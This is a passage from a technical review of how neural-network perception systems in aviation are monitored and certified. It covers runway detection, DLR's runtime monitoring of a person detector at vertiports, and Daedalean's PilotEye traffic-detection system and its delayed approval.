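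Bruvik and colleagues assume that corners fail independently, each with the same probability. Satellite operators have years of fault records, but nobody has comparable records for neural networks. If each corner fails in one image in 1,000 and the failures are independent, two corners would fail in about six images per million. If a tenth of the faulty corners came in pairs, for example because a shadow hid one end of the runway, two corners would fail in about 200 images per million.

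A separate check could examine what the network recognises in the image. Valentin and colleagues (2026) broke down a runway network's internal signals into 512 features, some of which responded to runway structure and others to incidental properties such as haze or colour. Their monitor uses 34 of these to judge whether the network has found enough of the runway for a usable result. On an artificial test set, it ranked a good image above a bad one 96% of the time. Such a monitor might reject an image even if the predicted runway corners happen to fit the expected geometry, but it depends on the same network and camera.

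### From diverse monitors to the Smart Eye

The 2020 Saab and Mälardalen design also has a single main network, but it uses several different monitors. A visible-light camera and two infrared cameras supply the images. One monitor estimates the network's uncertainty, another looks for temporary hardware errors, and a third compares each output with earlier ones. A fourth, which doesn't use a neural network, looks for the converging lines of the runway's edges and checks them against the main network's result. A second copy of the whole system protects against equipment failures.

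The design merges the three cameras' images before they reach the network, so it cannot compare detections between cameras. Forsberg and colleagues had built only a small part of it. They expected a real version to be extremely difficult, because both the network and the monitors would have to be safe, and the added complexity conflicts with aviation's preference for simple designs. They concluded that only the most valuable uses of neural networks would justify the effort.

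A later design gives the network a narrower task and adds a second source that does not use machine learning. *The Importance of a System-Level Approach When Bringing in New Technologies*, by Forsberg, Forsberg and Lindén, proposes a "Smart Eye" that helps pilots land in fog. In the landings they consider, a pilot may use an enhanced image from infrared cameras or radar instead of natural vision. At a set decision height, the pilot must identify certain lights, markings or runway surfaces, or go around. A similar rule applies at 100 feet. The Smart Eye finds these reference objects and shows the pilot where they are.

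A camera, a radar and an infrared sensor supply the pilot's display. A separate set of sensors, a short-wave infrared camera and a low-light amplifier, supplies the Smart Eye. One network detects lights, mainly using the amplifier because infrared cameras may not detect LED lamps. Another detects surfaces and markings, mainly using the infrared camera. The rules allow a pilot to continue on the basis of lights alone or of surfaces and markings alone, so a detection by either network can be enough. This makes the system available more often, but the two networks do not have to confirm each other's detections.

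The Smart Eye calculates each detected object's position on the ground and compares it with the stored positions of the airport's lights, markings and surfaces. If there is no match, it does not show the object to the pilot. A road with street lamps would therefore fail the check even if it looked like a runway.

### The Smart Eye's safety assessment

Forsberg and colleagues identify four failure conditions.

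| Failure condition | Effect | Severity | Limit per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reference object found by decision height | Go-around | Minor | 10⁻³ |
| Reference object lost below decision height | Go-around | Major | 10⁻⁵ |
| Reference object lost below 100 feet | Go-around | Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ |
| Detected object matched with the wrong stored object | Hard landing or flight into the ground | Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ |

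Losing the reference object becomes more dangerous as the aircraft descends, although the pilot responds the same way. A check that rejects too many correct detections is therefore a nuisance at decision height but a serious hazard just above the runway.

A wrong match is catastrophic because the pilot cannot notice it, so the system must meet DAL A and no single fault may cause a wrong match. Forsberg and colleagues argue that one can happen only if the Smart Eye misidentifies an object and the stored data are also corrupt or out of date. They consider this combination extremely unlikely but give no failure rates for it.

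The analysis uses invented failure rates to examine the loss of a reference object. With a single set of equipment, the design meets the limits for minor and major failure conditions but not for hazardous ones, so the analysis assumes that a real aircraft would carry a second system on standby.

Forsberg and colleagues call the Smart Eye design fictional and have not tested it. They also doubt that anyone can easily prove two networks independent. They left out obstacle detection, partly because locating an unknown object is harder than locating one whose position is already recorded, so the design does not address the most dangerous error near touchdown.

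### When the map is out of date

An outdated map usually makes the system reject correct detections. Valentin and colleagues created their artificial fault by moving the stored runway points 184 metres and leaving the network's output unchanged. An airport that extended its runway by 184 metres could produce the same mismatch, and the monitor would then reject good images on every approach until someone updated the database.

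It is more dangerous when the network and the map are out of date in the same way. Suppose an airport closes the first 300 metres of a runway for repairs but leaves the old markings visible. The network correctly detects the markings, they match the old map, and the system guides the aircraft towards the closed section. Training on specific airports, as Xwing does, could make this worse, because the training images may also predate the change.

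Forsberg and colleagues assume the map database is updated about every 28 days. If an airport made one unexpected change every five years and it reached the database 14 days late on average, the map would be wrong 0.8% of the time. Suppose the network also misidentified an object once every 1,000 hours, independently of the map. The two errors would coincide about 8 × 10⁻⁶ times per hour, almost 8,000 times the limit for a catastrophic failure. Many of these coincidences would be harmless, because the misidentified object would also have to match the wrong map entry to mislead the cross-check. But the designer has to show how many are harmless and cannot just assume that map errors are rare.

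### When satellite positioning fails

Jamming drowns out GPS signals, so the receiver loses its position and can warn the crew. Spoofing replaces the signals with false ones, and the receiver may keep reporting a plausible but wrong position.

One aim of the FAA and Daedalean study was to find out whether a vision system could serve as a backup in such cases. A camera does not depend on satellites or ground equipment, so GPS interference does not affect it directly. But Daedalean's system works only in daylight and good visibility, when a pilot could usually see the runway too.

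A vision system that replaces GPS cannot use GPS to check its own errors. Inertial navigation can provide a check for a short time. A constant acceleration error of 0.01 metres per second squared would make its position estimate drift by 18 metres in one minute and 162 metres in three. With that error, it could still reveal a sudden jump in the detector's output from the runway to a road beside it, but after a few minutes it could not reliably distinguish between two parallel runways.

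The Smart Eye is more vulnerable to false GPS positions because it uses the aircraft's position to calculate where detected objects are. If runway lights are 60 metres apart and the aircraft's position is wrong by 60 metres along the runway, each detected light lines up with the next one on the map, so most of the lights match and the check passes. Similarly, a sideways error equal to the distance between two parallel runways could make the check pass for the wrong runway. If the aircraft's position came from GPS alone, a single fault could cause the catastrophic failure condition, which the Smart Eye's safety requirements forbid.

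If vision and GPS disagree, the system needs a third source to determine which is wrong. An ILS could be that source, but many smaller airports do not have one, and a landing system that needs no ground equipment would be most useful at those airports.

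## Detecting people at an air-taxi landing site

Maps don't show people on a landing pad, so an aircraft has to find them with its own sensors. *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* (Torens, Jünger and colleagues, 2025) describes a neural network that the German Aerospace Center (DLR) built to do this with camera images. The system monitors whether the network can handle the flight conditions and camera images, rather than comparing the network's detections with another source.

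In the planned operation, an air taxi lands at a vertiport, a small landing site in a city. A downward-facing camera films the pad, and the network marks each person it detects. If anyone is on the pad, the air taxi must not land and may have to fly to another vertiport.

Failing to detect a person is immediately dangerous because the air taxi would land with someone below it. A false detection only causes a delay, as long as the aircraft can hover, get help from a pilot or land elsewhere. It becomes dangerous when those options run out, which an attacker could cause by triggering false detections at several vertiports at once.

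The network is YOLOv7-tiny, a small detector that processes up to 15 images a second on board. The team trained it on a public collection of aerial images and on pictures from earlier test flights.

### Separate limits for the aircraft and the network

EASA distinguishes between the operational domain (OD), which covers the whole system, and the operational design domain (ODD), which covers the learned component. The DLR team based the ODD on the available training images and engineering judgement.

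| Parameter | Aircraft (OD) | Network (ODD) | Effect on the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Height | 0–100 m | 20–50 m | People cover fewer pixels from higher up |
| Speed | 0–15 m/s | 0–10 m/s | Fast flight can cause blur |
| Camera angle from vertical | Up to 45° | Up to 10° | People look different from the side |
| Place | Cochstedt airfield | Four overlapping zones on the airfield | The background stays plain and familiar |

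The OD also requires daylight and good weather.

The last 20 metres of a landing are outside the network's ODD. At a descent rate of 2 metres a second, they take ten seconds, long enough for a person walking at 1.5 metres a second to cover 15 metres and reach the pad. A complete landing system would need training images from lower heights or another way to watch the pad.

Each parameter has its own sub-monitor, which compares a measurement with fixed limits. Satellite positioning gives the height above a mathematical model of the Earth, not above the ground, so the software subtracts the terrain elevation stored in a map. If the map left out a 30-metre building with a landing pad on its roof, an aircraft 10 metres above the pad would appear to be at 40 metres, and the monitor would wrongly accept the network's output.

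The position monitor warns when the aircraft approaches or crosses the edge of a zone. It also tracks whether the aircraft stays close to its planned route and reaches each waypoint in time.

Setting a fixed limit for each parameter doesn't account for combinations of conditions. At a speed of 10 metres a second, the ground moves across the image 2.5 times as fast from a height of 20 metres as from 50, so blur is more likely at the lower height. EASA's definition of an ODD allows the limits of one parameter to depend on another.

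### Recognising unfamiliar images

Height and speed readings cannot reveal a dirty lens or haze. Another monitor therefore calculates four properties of each camera image, on a scale from 0 to 1:

- Brightness is the average grey level divided by 255. Extreme values suggest under- or overexposure.
- Saturation is the average strength of the colours, which haze can reduce.
- Entropy measures how evenly the pixels are spread over the 256 possible grey levels. The team uses it as a substitute for contrast.
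- The edge value is the share of pixels where brightness changes sharply, as measured by a Laplacian filter.

If *p*(*i*) is the share of pixels with grey level *i*, the entropy is

*H* = −Σ *p*(*i*) × log₂ *p*(*i*)

The software divides the image's entropy by its maximum of 8. A plain grey image scores 0, and one that uses all grey levels equally scores 1. An image that is half black and half white scores 0.125, the same as one split evenly between two almost identical greys, so entropy is a rough measure of contrast.

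Fixed limits remove extreme images. To catch less obvious problems, the developers calculate the same properties for every training image and fit a curve to each property's distribution. They then choose cut-offs beyond which there are too few training images to justify trusting the network.

Separate cut-offs can miss an unusual combination of ordinary values. The monitor therefore also uses the Mahalanobis distance, which takes account of how the properties vary together. For two properties that lie *x* and *y* standard deviations from their averages and have a correlation of ρ,

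distance² = (*x*² − 2ρ*xy* + *y*²) ÷ (1 − ρ²)

Suppose entropy and edge values have a correlation of 0.8 in the training images. An image two standard deviations above average in both has a distance of 2.1. An image with entropy two standard deviations above average and an edge value two below, as might happen in a blurred picture of a varied scene, has a distance of 6.3. A cut-off of 4 would reject only the second image.

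### What happens after a warning

A software switch marks the network's detections as trustworthy only if the flight conditions are within the operational design domain (ODD) and the image resembles the training data. In the flight tests, the software drew the detections and warnings onto the video and sent it to an operator on the ground. The software had no link to the autopilot.

In the proposed design, a warning light comes on and a counter shows how many images the monitor has rejected in the last 30 seconds. The system disables the automated landing and hands control to a pilot, who can also look for people in the video.

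A remote pilot is a weak fallback when dirt on the lens or poor light degrades the image, because the pilot would also struggle to see people in the video. The pilot would need another camera or someone at the vertiport.

### Twelve flights over mannequins

The team tested the system in October 2022 with a six-rotor drone at Cochstedt airport in Germany. The site had two vertiports and six containers that stood in for buildings. Mannequins replaced people so that the drone did not have to fly over anyone.

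| Flight | Height | Speed | Camera | Position relative to the ODD limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 7, 8 | 40 m | 5 m/s | Vertical | Inside |
| 3 | 20 m, then 30 m | 5 m/s | Vertical | Inside |
| 4 | 20 m | 15 m/s | Vertical | Too fast |
| 5 | 80 m | 5 m/s | Vertical | Too high |
| 6 | 10 m | 5 m/s | Vertical | Too low |
| 9, 10 | 40 m | 5 m/s | Tilted 45° | Camera angle too large |
| 11 | 15 m | 15 m/s | Vertical | Too low and too fast |
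| 12 | 40 m | 5 m/s | Vertical, tape on lens | Inside, but with blurred images |

The flights produced 6,993 images. The team labelled a random sample of 587, which contained 684 objects to detect. Over all the labelled images, the network had a precision of 0.74 and a recall of 0.51, so it missed about 335 objects and made about 120 false detections. For images inside the ODD, precision was 0.96 and recall was 0.87.

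Filtering the images did not help the network detect the mannequins it missed outside the ODD, but the monitor could warn the pilot not to rely on the result.

The network performed much better inside the ODD in the tests, but the results do not establish exactly where the limits should be. For example, no flight took place between 40 and 80 metres, so the results do not show whether 50 metres is the right maximum. The images also came from a single airfield in good daylight, with mannequins fixed upright on base plates. Recall could be lower for people who are sitting or lying down, or at a vertiport with a busier background.

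For the last flight, the team put three layers of transparent tape over the lens to imitate a sensor fault. Brightness, saturation and entropy hardly changed, but the edge value never exceeded 0.01, compared with at least 0.1 in the other images. Any threshold between these values would have separated the two groups perfectly.

This was an easy test because the tape blurred the whole image. If a droplet removed all the edges from 5% of an image, the image's edge value might fall only from 0.1 to 0.095, which would look normal even if the droplet hid a person. The team did not test the monitor in darkness or haze.

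### The runtime-assurance pattern

The DLR design is based on runtime assurance, in which a simpler, assured system supervises a complex function and can switch to a safe fallback. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, trace the idea to a 1998 proposal for control systems called the simplex architecture. The aviation version is ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), also known as F3269, which ASTM wrote mainly for drones. It has five parts:

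1. The complex function, such as a neural network, normally supplies the output.
2. An input manager checks incoming data, for example by rejecting a compass heading above 360 degrees.
3. A safety monitor looks for signs that the aircraft could become unsafe.
4. A recovery function provides a safe alternative, such as hovering. ASTM also allows a human to do this.
5. A switch passes on the output that the monitor selects.

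The monitor has to act before the aircraft reaches a safety limit. If a drone must stay below 100 metres, climbs at 5 metres a second and could take three seconds to stop climbing, the monitor must intervene at 85 metres or lower.

F3269 permits operation only where both the monitor and a recovery function work. An air taxi with a nearly empty battery might have a perfect monitor but be unable to reach another vertiport. F3269 would not permit its approach unless it had another safe option.

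Nagarajan and colleagues explain that the monitor, switch and recovery function must meet the assurance level required for the complex function's task. DLR did not attempt this in its tests, nor did it use the separate hardware for the network and monitor that certification would require.

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, already in service on the F-16 fighter, takes control from the pilot when a crash into the ground is imminent and returns it once the aircraft is clear. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) lists the system's requirements, which include not activating during landings or when a supporting subsystem has failed.

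However, *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) points out that this system contains no machine learning. The complex function is the human pilot, and the monitor can calculate the danger from the aircraft's movement and a terrain map. A monitor that could tell whether a person was on a landing pad would itself be a person detector. The DLR monitor avoids this problem by checking the conditions instead.

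### Where a fallback can guarantee the right answer

Christensen and colleagues' safety net stores corrections for the networks' errors, which guarantees the right collision-avoidance manoeuvre at every grid point. Without these corrections, the networks choose the right manoeuvre at 99.65% of the points for horizontal avoidance and 97.77% for vertical avoidance. The complete horizontal system takes up 4.8 mebibytes and the vertical one 223 mebibytes, compared with at least 4,096 mebibytes for a conventional table.

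The guarantee does not cover situations between grid points, which the software rounds to the nearest point. At long range, neighbouring points are 8,000 feet apart, so rounding can change the distance to the other aircraft by up to 4,000 feet (1.2 kilometres). The horizontal demonstration also fixes both aircraft's speeds at 200 feet a second. Christensen and colleagues estimate that covering the full range of conditions would take about 1.2 billion points for each part of the system, instead of 53,792.

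Like the sign detector, a person detector has no table of correct answers, so a runtime monitor can only restrict when the detector operates.

### When sensors agree because none can see

An air taxi could also cross-check its camera with LiDAR, but thick haze or fog could make both sensors miss a person, and the cross-check would then wrongly confirm that the pad is empty. A visibility monitor could warn of these conditions regardless of what the two detectors report.

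A cross-check is more useful when only one detector is wrong. If the camera network misses a person in clear weather because their grey coat matches the concrete, the monitor would probably find nothing unusual, but LiDAR might detect the person.

The monitor is more independent if it does not rely on the main camera. At dusk, for example, automatic exposure could keep the image's average brightness normal while making the image noisier. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* describes a separate sensing channel for conditions such as poor light and low visibility. It also cites an objection that the main perception system will have better sensors than its monitor, so both should use the same ones. The objection matters less for measuring something like the light level, which does not require a sophisticated sensor.

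### Errors inside the limits and needless warnings

Even inside the operational design domain, the DLR network missed 13% of the mannequins. Hovering gives the network more chances to detect a person, but it may miss the same person in every image if the cause of the miss persists.

*Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* notes that developers struggle to specify a monitor for such errors because they do not know in advance which familiar-looking inputs will cause them. Many monitors for unfamiliar inputs are also trained models, which makes them hard to assure too. Under current processes, a system using a network developed to DAL C could meet DAL A only if it detected every network failure under all operating conditions. According to the paper, this is unlikely to be feasible.

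Stricter cut-offs would reject more bad images but also more good ones. If the cut-off for each of the four image properties independently rejected 1% of normal images, the monitor would reject about 4% of them. At 15 images a second, that is about 35 false warnings a minute. A designer could make the system wait for several rejections within a few seconds before aborting a landing, but it would then react more slowly to a real problem. ASTM recommends specifying an acceptable false-alarm rate and preventing rapid switching between the complex function and the fallback.

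If false warnings caused 2% of landings to be aborted, an air taxi making 20 landings a day would abort one every two or three days. Each time, it would need enough battery power to hover or fly elsewhere. In widespread haze, the warning could be correct at every vertiport within range, so the operator would need to check visibility at the alternatives before take-off.

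## A camera system for spotting other aircraft on its way to certification

Daedalean, the Swiss company that tested runway detection with the FAA, also makes a camera system that warns pilots about other aircraft. The aeroplane version, PilotEye, began as a joint project with the US manufacturer Avidyne. The helicopter version is called Ailumina Vista. According to AOPA's *Daedalean PilotEye*, in 2025 no regulator had yet approved a safety-critical AI product for civil aircraft, and Daedalean expected PilotEye to be the first.

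The system looks for traffic that other equipment cannot detect. Many aircraft broadcast their positions by radio (ADS-B), and the Traffic Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) finds others by querying their transponders. Neither method detects non-cooperative traffic, such as birds or a glider without a transponder.

### From camera image to cockpit display

Staff from EASA and Daedalean studied the design together in 2020 and 2021. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) describes an example with a 12-megapixel colour camera on the aircraft's nose. Conventional software masks any part of the aircraft visible in the image, standardises the colours, and cuts the image into 512 × 512-pixel tiles. An image of 4,290 × 2,800 pixels needs at least 54 tiles.

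A real installation would probably have several cameras, since the example requires a view 220 degrees wide. If three cameras split that view evenly, each degree would span about 59 pixels. A light aircraft with a ten-metre wingspan would then be 17 pixels wide at 2 kilometres and 7 pixels wide at 5 kilometres.

A neural network searches each tile and scores every box for each type of aircraft and for "no object". In one of the report's examples, an aeroplane and a helicopter each score 0.45 and "no object" scores 0.1. The type is uncertain, but if the scores are accurate probabilities, there is a 90% chance that something is there. A rule that required one type to score above 0.5 would discard this detection.

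A tracker then links detections from successive images. It contains no machine learning, which makes the safety analysis easier. A new detection starts a tentative track, which the pilot does not see. If later detections match the track, the tracker confirms it and sends it to the display. When the network misses the aircraft in some images, the tracker extrapolates the aircraft's position from its earlier movement, and deletes the track if no more detections follow.

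For each confirmed track, the system gives the aircraft's type, size, relative position and time to collision. One camera cannot measure distance directly, but for an aircraft approaching at a steady speed,

time to collision = width in the image ÷ growth in width per second

An aircraft 2 kilometres away and closing at 100 metres a second is 20 seconds from a collision. Its 17-pixel image grows by only 0.85 pixels a second, so the tracker has to combine many images to measure the growth. A bounding box that is always 10% too narrow does not affect the estimated time to collision, because it reduces the width and the growth by the same percentage.

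The cockpit display shows these tracks alongside traffic from TCAS, with different symbols for each source. It can also show an enlarged picture of each detected object, which helps the pilot recognise false detections. During development, a network labelled a traffic cone as a helicopter, possibly because its training images showed a helicopter with a cone-shaped rotor mast. A pilot would spot that mistake immediately, but Cima and colleagues point out that it is much harder to give the pilot a useful explanation when the system detects nothing.

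The example system works only in daylight and good visibility, and it stops giving output below 300 feet (90 metres), where vehicles on the ground could cause false alarms. AOPA reports that performance declines as visibility worsens and that Daedalean is working on adding infrared cameras.

### What broadcast positions can confirm

In *Inside Daedalean's push to certify machine learning avionics for the eVTOL era* (Scerri, 2025), Bas Gouverneur, then Daedalean's chief executive, said the system already integrated ADS-B and FLARM, a radio system common in gliders. If a broadcast places an aircraft where the camera detects one, that is strong evidence that the detection is real. The association gate has to allow for delays, because an aircraft 1 kilometre away crossing the view at 60 metres a second moves about 200 pixels in one second.

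A missing broadcast is much weaker evidence. Let *r* be the share of camera tracks that are real aircraft, and *b* the share of those aircraft whose broadcasts the receiver picks up. If false tracks never match a broadcast, the probability that an unmatched track is real is

P(real | no match) = *r*(1 − *b*) ÷ (*r*(1 − *b*) + 1 − *r*)

The table assumes that half of all camera tracks are real.

| Real aircraft with a received broadcast | Probability that an unmatched track is real |
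|---|---|
| 99% | 1% |
| 90% | 9% |
| 70% | 23% |
| 30% | 41% |

A missing signal is good evidence of a false detection in airspace where almost every aircraft broadcasts, but not near a gliding club, where fewer do. A system that deleted every unmatched track would show the pilot only aircraft that the receiver had already found, which would defeat the purpose of the camera.

ADS-B broadcasts can also reveal missed detections. If a broadcast places an aircraft in clear view of the camera and the system does not detect it, the network has probably missed it. A developer could use such cases to measure recall without labelling every image by hand. But the result would apply only to aircraft that broadcast their position, and a slender white glider may be harder to detect than the aircraft that usually carry transponders.

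### The W-shaped process

Engineers often draw conventional development as a V, with requirements and design on the way down and testing on the way up. EASA and Daedalean's first joint report, in 2020, added a second V for training the network, which makes a W. Cima and colleagues describe the stages as follows, with examples here from traffic detection:

1. **Requirements.** Engineers specify what the network must detect and in what conditions, such as light aircraft in daylight.
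2. **Data management.** They collect and label images that represent those conditions, and divide them into sets for training, validation and testing.
3. **Learning process management.** They choose the types of network to try, the performance measures and the training software.
4. **Model training.** They train several networks, compare them on the validation images and select the best.
5. **Learning process verification.** They run the selected network on the test images and study its failures. The results feed into the safety assessment.
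6. **Model implementation.** They convert the network for the aircraft's computer, for example by storing its weights with fewer digits.
7. **Inference model verification and integration.** They check that the converted network still performs well enough and runs within its time and memory limits.
8. **Independent data and learning verification.** They check that the data met the requirements and that the team used them correctly throughout.
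9. **Requirements verification.** They test the complete system against its original requirements.

The process can produce a statistical guarantee of the form

average error in use < average error measured in development + ε

The margin ε shrinks as the amount of data grows. The guarantee holds only if the images in flight come from the same distribution as the development data, and it covers only the average error. A network that misses 80% of white gliders against cloud and 3% of all other aircraft would have an overall miss rate of only 4.5% if those gliders made up 2% of the traffic. Cima and colleagues therefore want developers to measure errors separately for different operating conditions.

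### Monitoring the images without lowering the assurance level

During flight, a monitor has to check that the images still resemble the development data. The example's monitor can measure brightness, contrast and entropy, much like DLR's, but Cima and colleagues suggest measuring them separately in each part of the image. A droplet that barely changes the average for the whole image could then stand out in one region. They also warn against relying on brightness correction, because software can brighten a very dark image to a normal level but cannot restore details the camera did not record.

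Cima and colleagues argue against using a monitor to justify a lower assurance level for the network. They note that EASA did not recognise the 2017 version of ASTM's F3269 as an acceptable way to comply with its rules. A monitor that could recognise missed aircraft would have to be a detector itself, and they argue that it would then probably be better to put the extra effort into the network. Even a perfect monitor would reveal the network's failures without making them less frequent.

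Cima and colleagues treat the network, the tracker and the image monitor as one unit with a relatively high assurance level, which an outside monitor cannot reduce. This is stricter than the approach used for the runway sign classifier, where two DAL D networks and a comparison between them support a DAL C function. They leave open whether future work could give credit for outside monitoring.

### How tracking changes the error rate

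Without a tracker, a detector that makes a false detection in 0.1% of images has a 63% chance of making at least one in 1,000 images, if the errors are independent. A tracker removes many of these errors, but how many depends on how they are spread over time.

Cima and colleagues distinguish isolated errors, which a tiny change in the image might correct, from errors in conditions where the network had too little training data or the task is inherently harder. The second kind tends to continue from one image to the next. The public version of their report omits Daedalean's tracking analysis for confidentiality, but a simple rule shows the difference. Suppose the tracker confirms an aircraft when the network detects it in at least three of five images. Two isolated misses would not prevent confirmation, but an error that lasted for three of the five images would.

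| Error | How it is spread | Rate per image | Rate after tracking |
|---|---|---|---|
| False detection | Evenly over all images | 1% | 0.001% |
| False detection | In half the images during 2% of the flight | 1% | 1% |
| Missed aircraft | Evenly over all images | 20% | 5.8% |
| Missed aircraft | One aircraft in five, in every image | 20% | 20% |

The table counts false detections at one place in the view and treats images as independent within each condition. The two rows for false detections have the same average network error, but their rates after tracking differ by a factor of a thousand, so a developer cannot calculate the tracker's benefit from the average error alone.

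Extrapolation has a similar limit. If the tracker deletes a track after five misses in a row and the network misses 20% of images at random, the chance of missing five given images is about 1 in 3,000. But if the aircraft flies into glare, the network may miss it in every image. The display then briefly shows an extrapolated position, which will be wrong if the other aircraft turns.

Trackers also commonly use a Kalman filter, which combines each new measurement with a prediction from earlier ones. The standard version assumes that measurement errors average zero and do not depend on each other. If the network always places boxes too low on distant aircraft, filtering smooths the track but leaves it too low.

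### The safety assessment

Cima and colleagues assess one version that only advises a pilot and another that supplies information to a fully autonomous aircraft. A "threat" in the table is another aircraft that may be on a collision course.

| Failure condition | Pilot advisory | Autonomous aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of detection, with a warning, no threat | Minor | Minor |
| Loss of detection, with a warning, threat present | Minor | Hazardous |
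| Loss of detection, no warning, no threat | Major | Hazardous |
| Loss of detection, no warning, threat present | Hazardous | Catastrophic |
| Misleading detections, no warning, no threat | Major | Catastrophic |
| Misleading detections, no warning, threat present | Hazardous | Catastrophic |

For the advisory version, the assessment treats a warned loss the same whether or not a threat is present. For the autonomous version, it puts all misleading detections in one category. A false detection can be catastrophic in an autonomous aircraft because it could make the aircraft pitch down close to the ground, whereas a pilot can look outside before responding.

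The advisory ratings depend on pilots looking for traffic as carefully as they would without the system. That assumption may be optimistic, because pilots could start to look outside less often after months of reliable warnings. The ratings do not depend on air traffic control noticing a conflict.

PilotEye's target is DAL C, although the assessment of the example system includes hazardous conditions, which normally require DAL B in large aeroplanes. The public report omits the fault trees and the level assignments. One possible argument for DAL C is that a hazardous outcome needs both a failure and a threat. If a threat occurs once every 1,000 flight hours, and the equipment fails without warning once every 100,000 hours and stays failed for an hour, the two would coincide about 10⁻⁸ times per hour. This is within the hazardous limit of 10⁻⁷.

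This argument does not work for aircraft that the network misses while the equipment is working normally. If the network failed to detect 5% of threats, it would miss one 5 × 10⁻⁵ times per hour, 500 times the limit. In the study that James and colleagues cite, pilots failed to spot 14% of the traffic they knew was nearby. If the pilot's misses were independent of the network's, both would miss the same threat 7 × 10⁻⁶ times per hour, still 70 times the limit.

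The pilot alone would miss 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ threats per hour in this example, so the system would reduce missed threats by a factor of 20 but still leave the rate far above the limit. It therefore matters whether a regulator treats each missed aircraft as a failure of the system or accepts a certain miss rate as normal performance. The benefit may be smaller than calculated, because glare and haze affect both the camera and the pilot's eyes.

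### Missed target dates

A company article republished as Future Transport News' *Behind the Scenes* describes PilotEye as the first product to use Daedalean's technology. Daedalean handles its own algorithms and uses existing standards for aircraft systems, software and hardware (ARP4754, DO-178C and DO-254). According to the article, moving from DAL C to DAL A requires more verification but doesn't change how the company implements the system. Christensen and colleagues are less optimistic about going beyond DAL C.

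The expected approval date has slipped repeatedly. In May 2023, Avidyne was aiming for approval that year (Hughes, 2023, *The AI co-pilots set to feature on general aviation aircraft first*). By February 2024, the target was the end of 2024 or early 2025 (AIN, 2024). In June 2025, the target for both PilotEye and Ailumina Vista was the end of 2025 (AIN, 2025), which Gouverneur repeated in August.

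By then, the FAA and EASA had completed two of four audits. Regulators normally use these audits to review, in turn, a project's plans, development, verification and finished product. The first two therefore come before the regulators judge most of the test evidence, the hardest part of the case for a neural network. AOPA reported that the third audit was due to begin in summer 2025.

Destinus, a European maker of military drones and missiles, completed its purchase of Daedalean for 180 million Swiss francs in December 2025 (ASDNews, 2025). Destinus (2026) says that Daedalean will continue its civil work, but most of the uses it lists are military, and it put Gouverneur in charge of military programmes. The announcement describes Daedalean's technology as "certified" without naming a certificate. As of October 2026, neither the companies nor the regulators appear to have announced an approval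 of PilotEye or Ailumina Vista.

### Rules that are still in draft

PilotEye's developers are seeking approval before the industry has agreed on a standard for machine learning. In October 2026, the *Artificial Intelligence* page of EUROCAE, the European aviation standards body, still listed ED-324 (also called ARP6983) as a draft, with a target publication date of 31 December. Supporting information and worked examples are due in mid-2027. ED-324 deals mainly with developing the learned component, and engineers still have to justify redundancy and independence under system-level guidelines such as ARP4754.

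In NPA 2025-07, published in November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications and guidance for trustworthy AI in aviation. Ryan (September 2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that the agency was moving towards requirements for particular areas of aviation. EASA has also proposed a third issue of its concept paper on machine learning. In the second issue, from 2024, developers are asked to decide whether learning assurance leaves enough risk to need another layer of protection, such as a monitor with a conventional backup, but a second sensor is not required in every system.

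The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024), a non-binding plan, distinguishes systems that finish learning before use from those that keep learning in service, and favours starting with lower-risk applications. PilotEye belongs to the first group because its weights stay fixed in flight. The FAA's ordinary safety rules also apply, including the principle for large aeroplanes that multiple failures count as a single failure unless they are shown to be independent.

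This principle would limit the credit for adding cameras. When Scerri asked about redundancy, Gouverneur said that the system supports several cameras and that each keeps working with insects or dust on part of its lens. However, all the cameras face the same glare, and the same network processes their images. ADS-B fails for different reasons, but it is no backup for detecting aircraft that do not broadcast.

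### Detect-and-avoid requirements for drones

A drone flying beyond its pilot's view needs a detect-and-avoid system because nobody on board can look for traffic. In the United States, the FAA's proposed Part 108 would set general rules for such flights. The version published in August 2025 would require drones to give way to aircraft that broadcast their positions, and to detect non-broadcasting aircraft mainly in busy controlled airspace and over the most densely populated areas.

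Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Vigilant Aerospace tests FlightHorizon PILOT Detect-and-Avoid system* describes tests of two versions of the company's system, which reflect the same distinction. The light version has a receiver for broadcasts, and the larger one adds a radar for non-cooperative traffic. Both calculate avoidance manoeuvres with the FAA's ACAS-X algorithms. Neither account gives detection distances or false-alarm rates.

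In Europe, the Specific Operations Risk Assessment ties the detection requirement to the risk of meeting crewed aircraft. The operator should plan to detect about 50% of the aircraft in the surrounding airspace at the low performance level, and about 90% at the medium level. If 70% of local aircraft broadcast and the drone receives every signal, a receiver alone meets the low-level requirement. To reach 90%, a camera or radar would have to detect two-thirds of the remaining aircraft. Near a gliding club where only 20% broadcast, it would have to detect seven-eighths of the remaining aircraft.

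Canada has a separate standard for detect-and-avoid systems, which a manufacturer can meet with equipment on the ground. Canadian UAVs (2026) announced in July that the Canadian regulator had accepted its ground radar under this standard after 50,000 hours of operation. Drone operators can now cite the manufacturer's evidence instead of producing their own. A ground radar adds no weight to the drone, but it protects only flights within its range.

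| | Broadcast receiver | Ordinary camera | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detects non-cooperative aircraft | No | Yes | Yes |
| Distance | Calculated from the broadcast position | Estimated from the image | Measured |
| Works in darkness | Yes | Poorly | Yes |
| Typical reason for a miss | Transponder absent or switched off | Glare, haze or low contrast | Weak echo or echoes from the ground |

Radar measures distance, so it can help distinguish a small aircraft nearby from a large one far away when both look the same size to a camera. For example, a glider with a 15-metre wingspan 1 kilometre away looks as wide as an airliner with a 60-metre wingspan 4 kilometres away. The camera system can use the aircraft's type to estimate its size, and from that its distance, but if the network misidentifies the type, the distance will be wrong too.

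Camera-only research systems can still detect aircraft early enough to be useful. James and colleagues' method detected a Cessna at a mean distance of 2,445 metres, which gives a drone about 24 seconds' warning at a closing speed of 100 metres a second. But some detections happened at shorter distances, and a detect-and-avoid requirement concerns how many aircraft the drone detects in time to avoid them. The published tests can't be fairly compared with those of Vigilant's radar version, because nobody has reported results for both systems on the same encounters.

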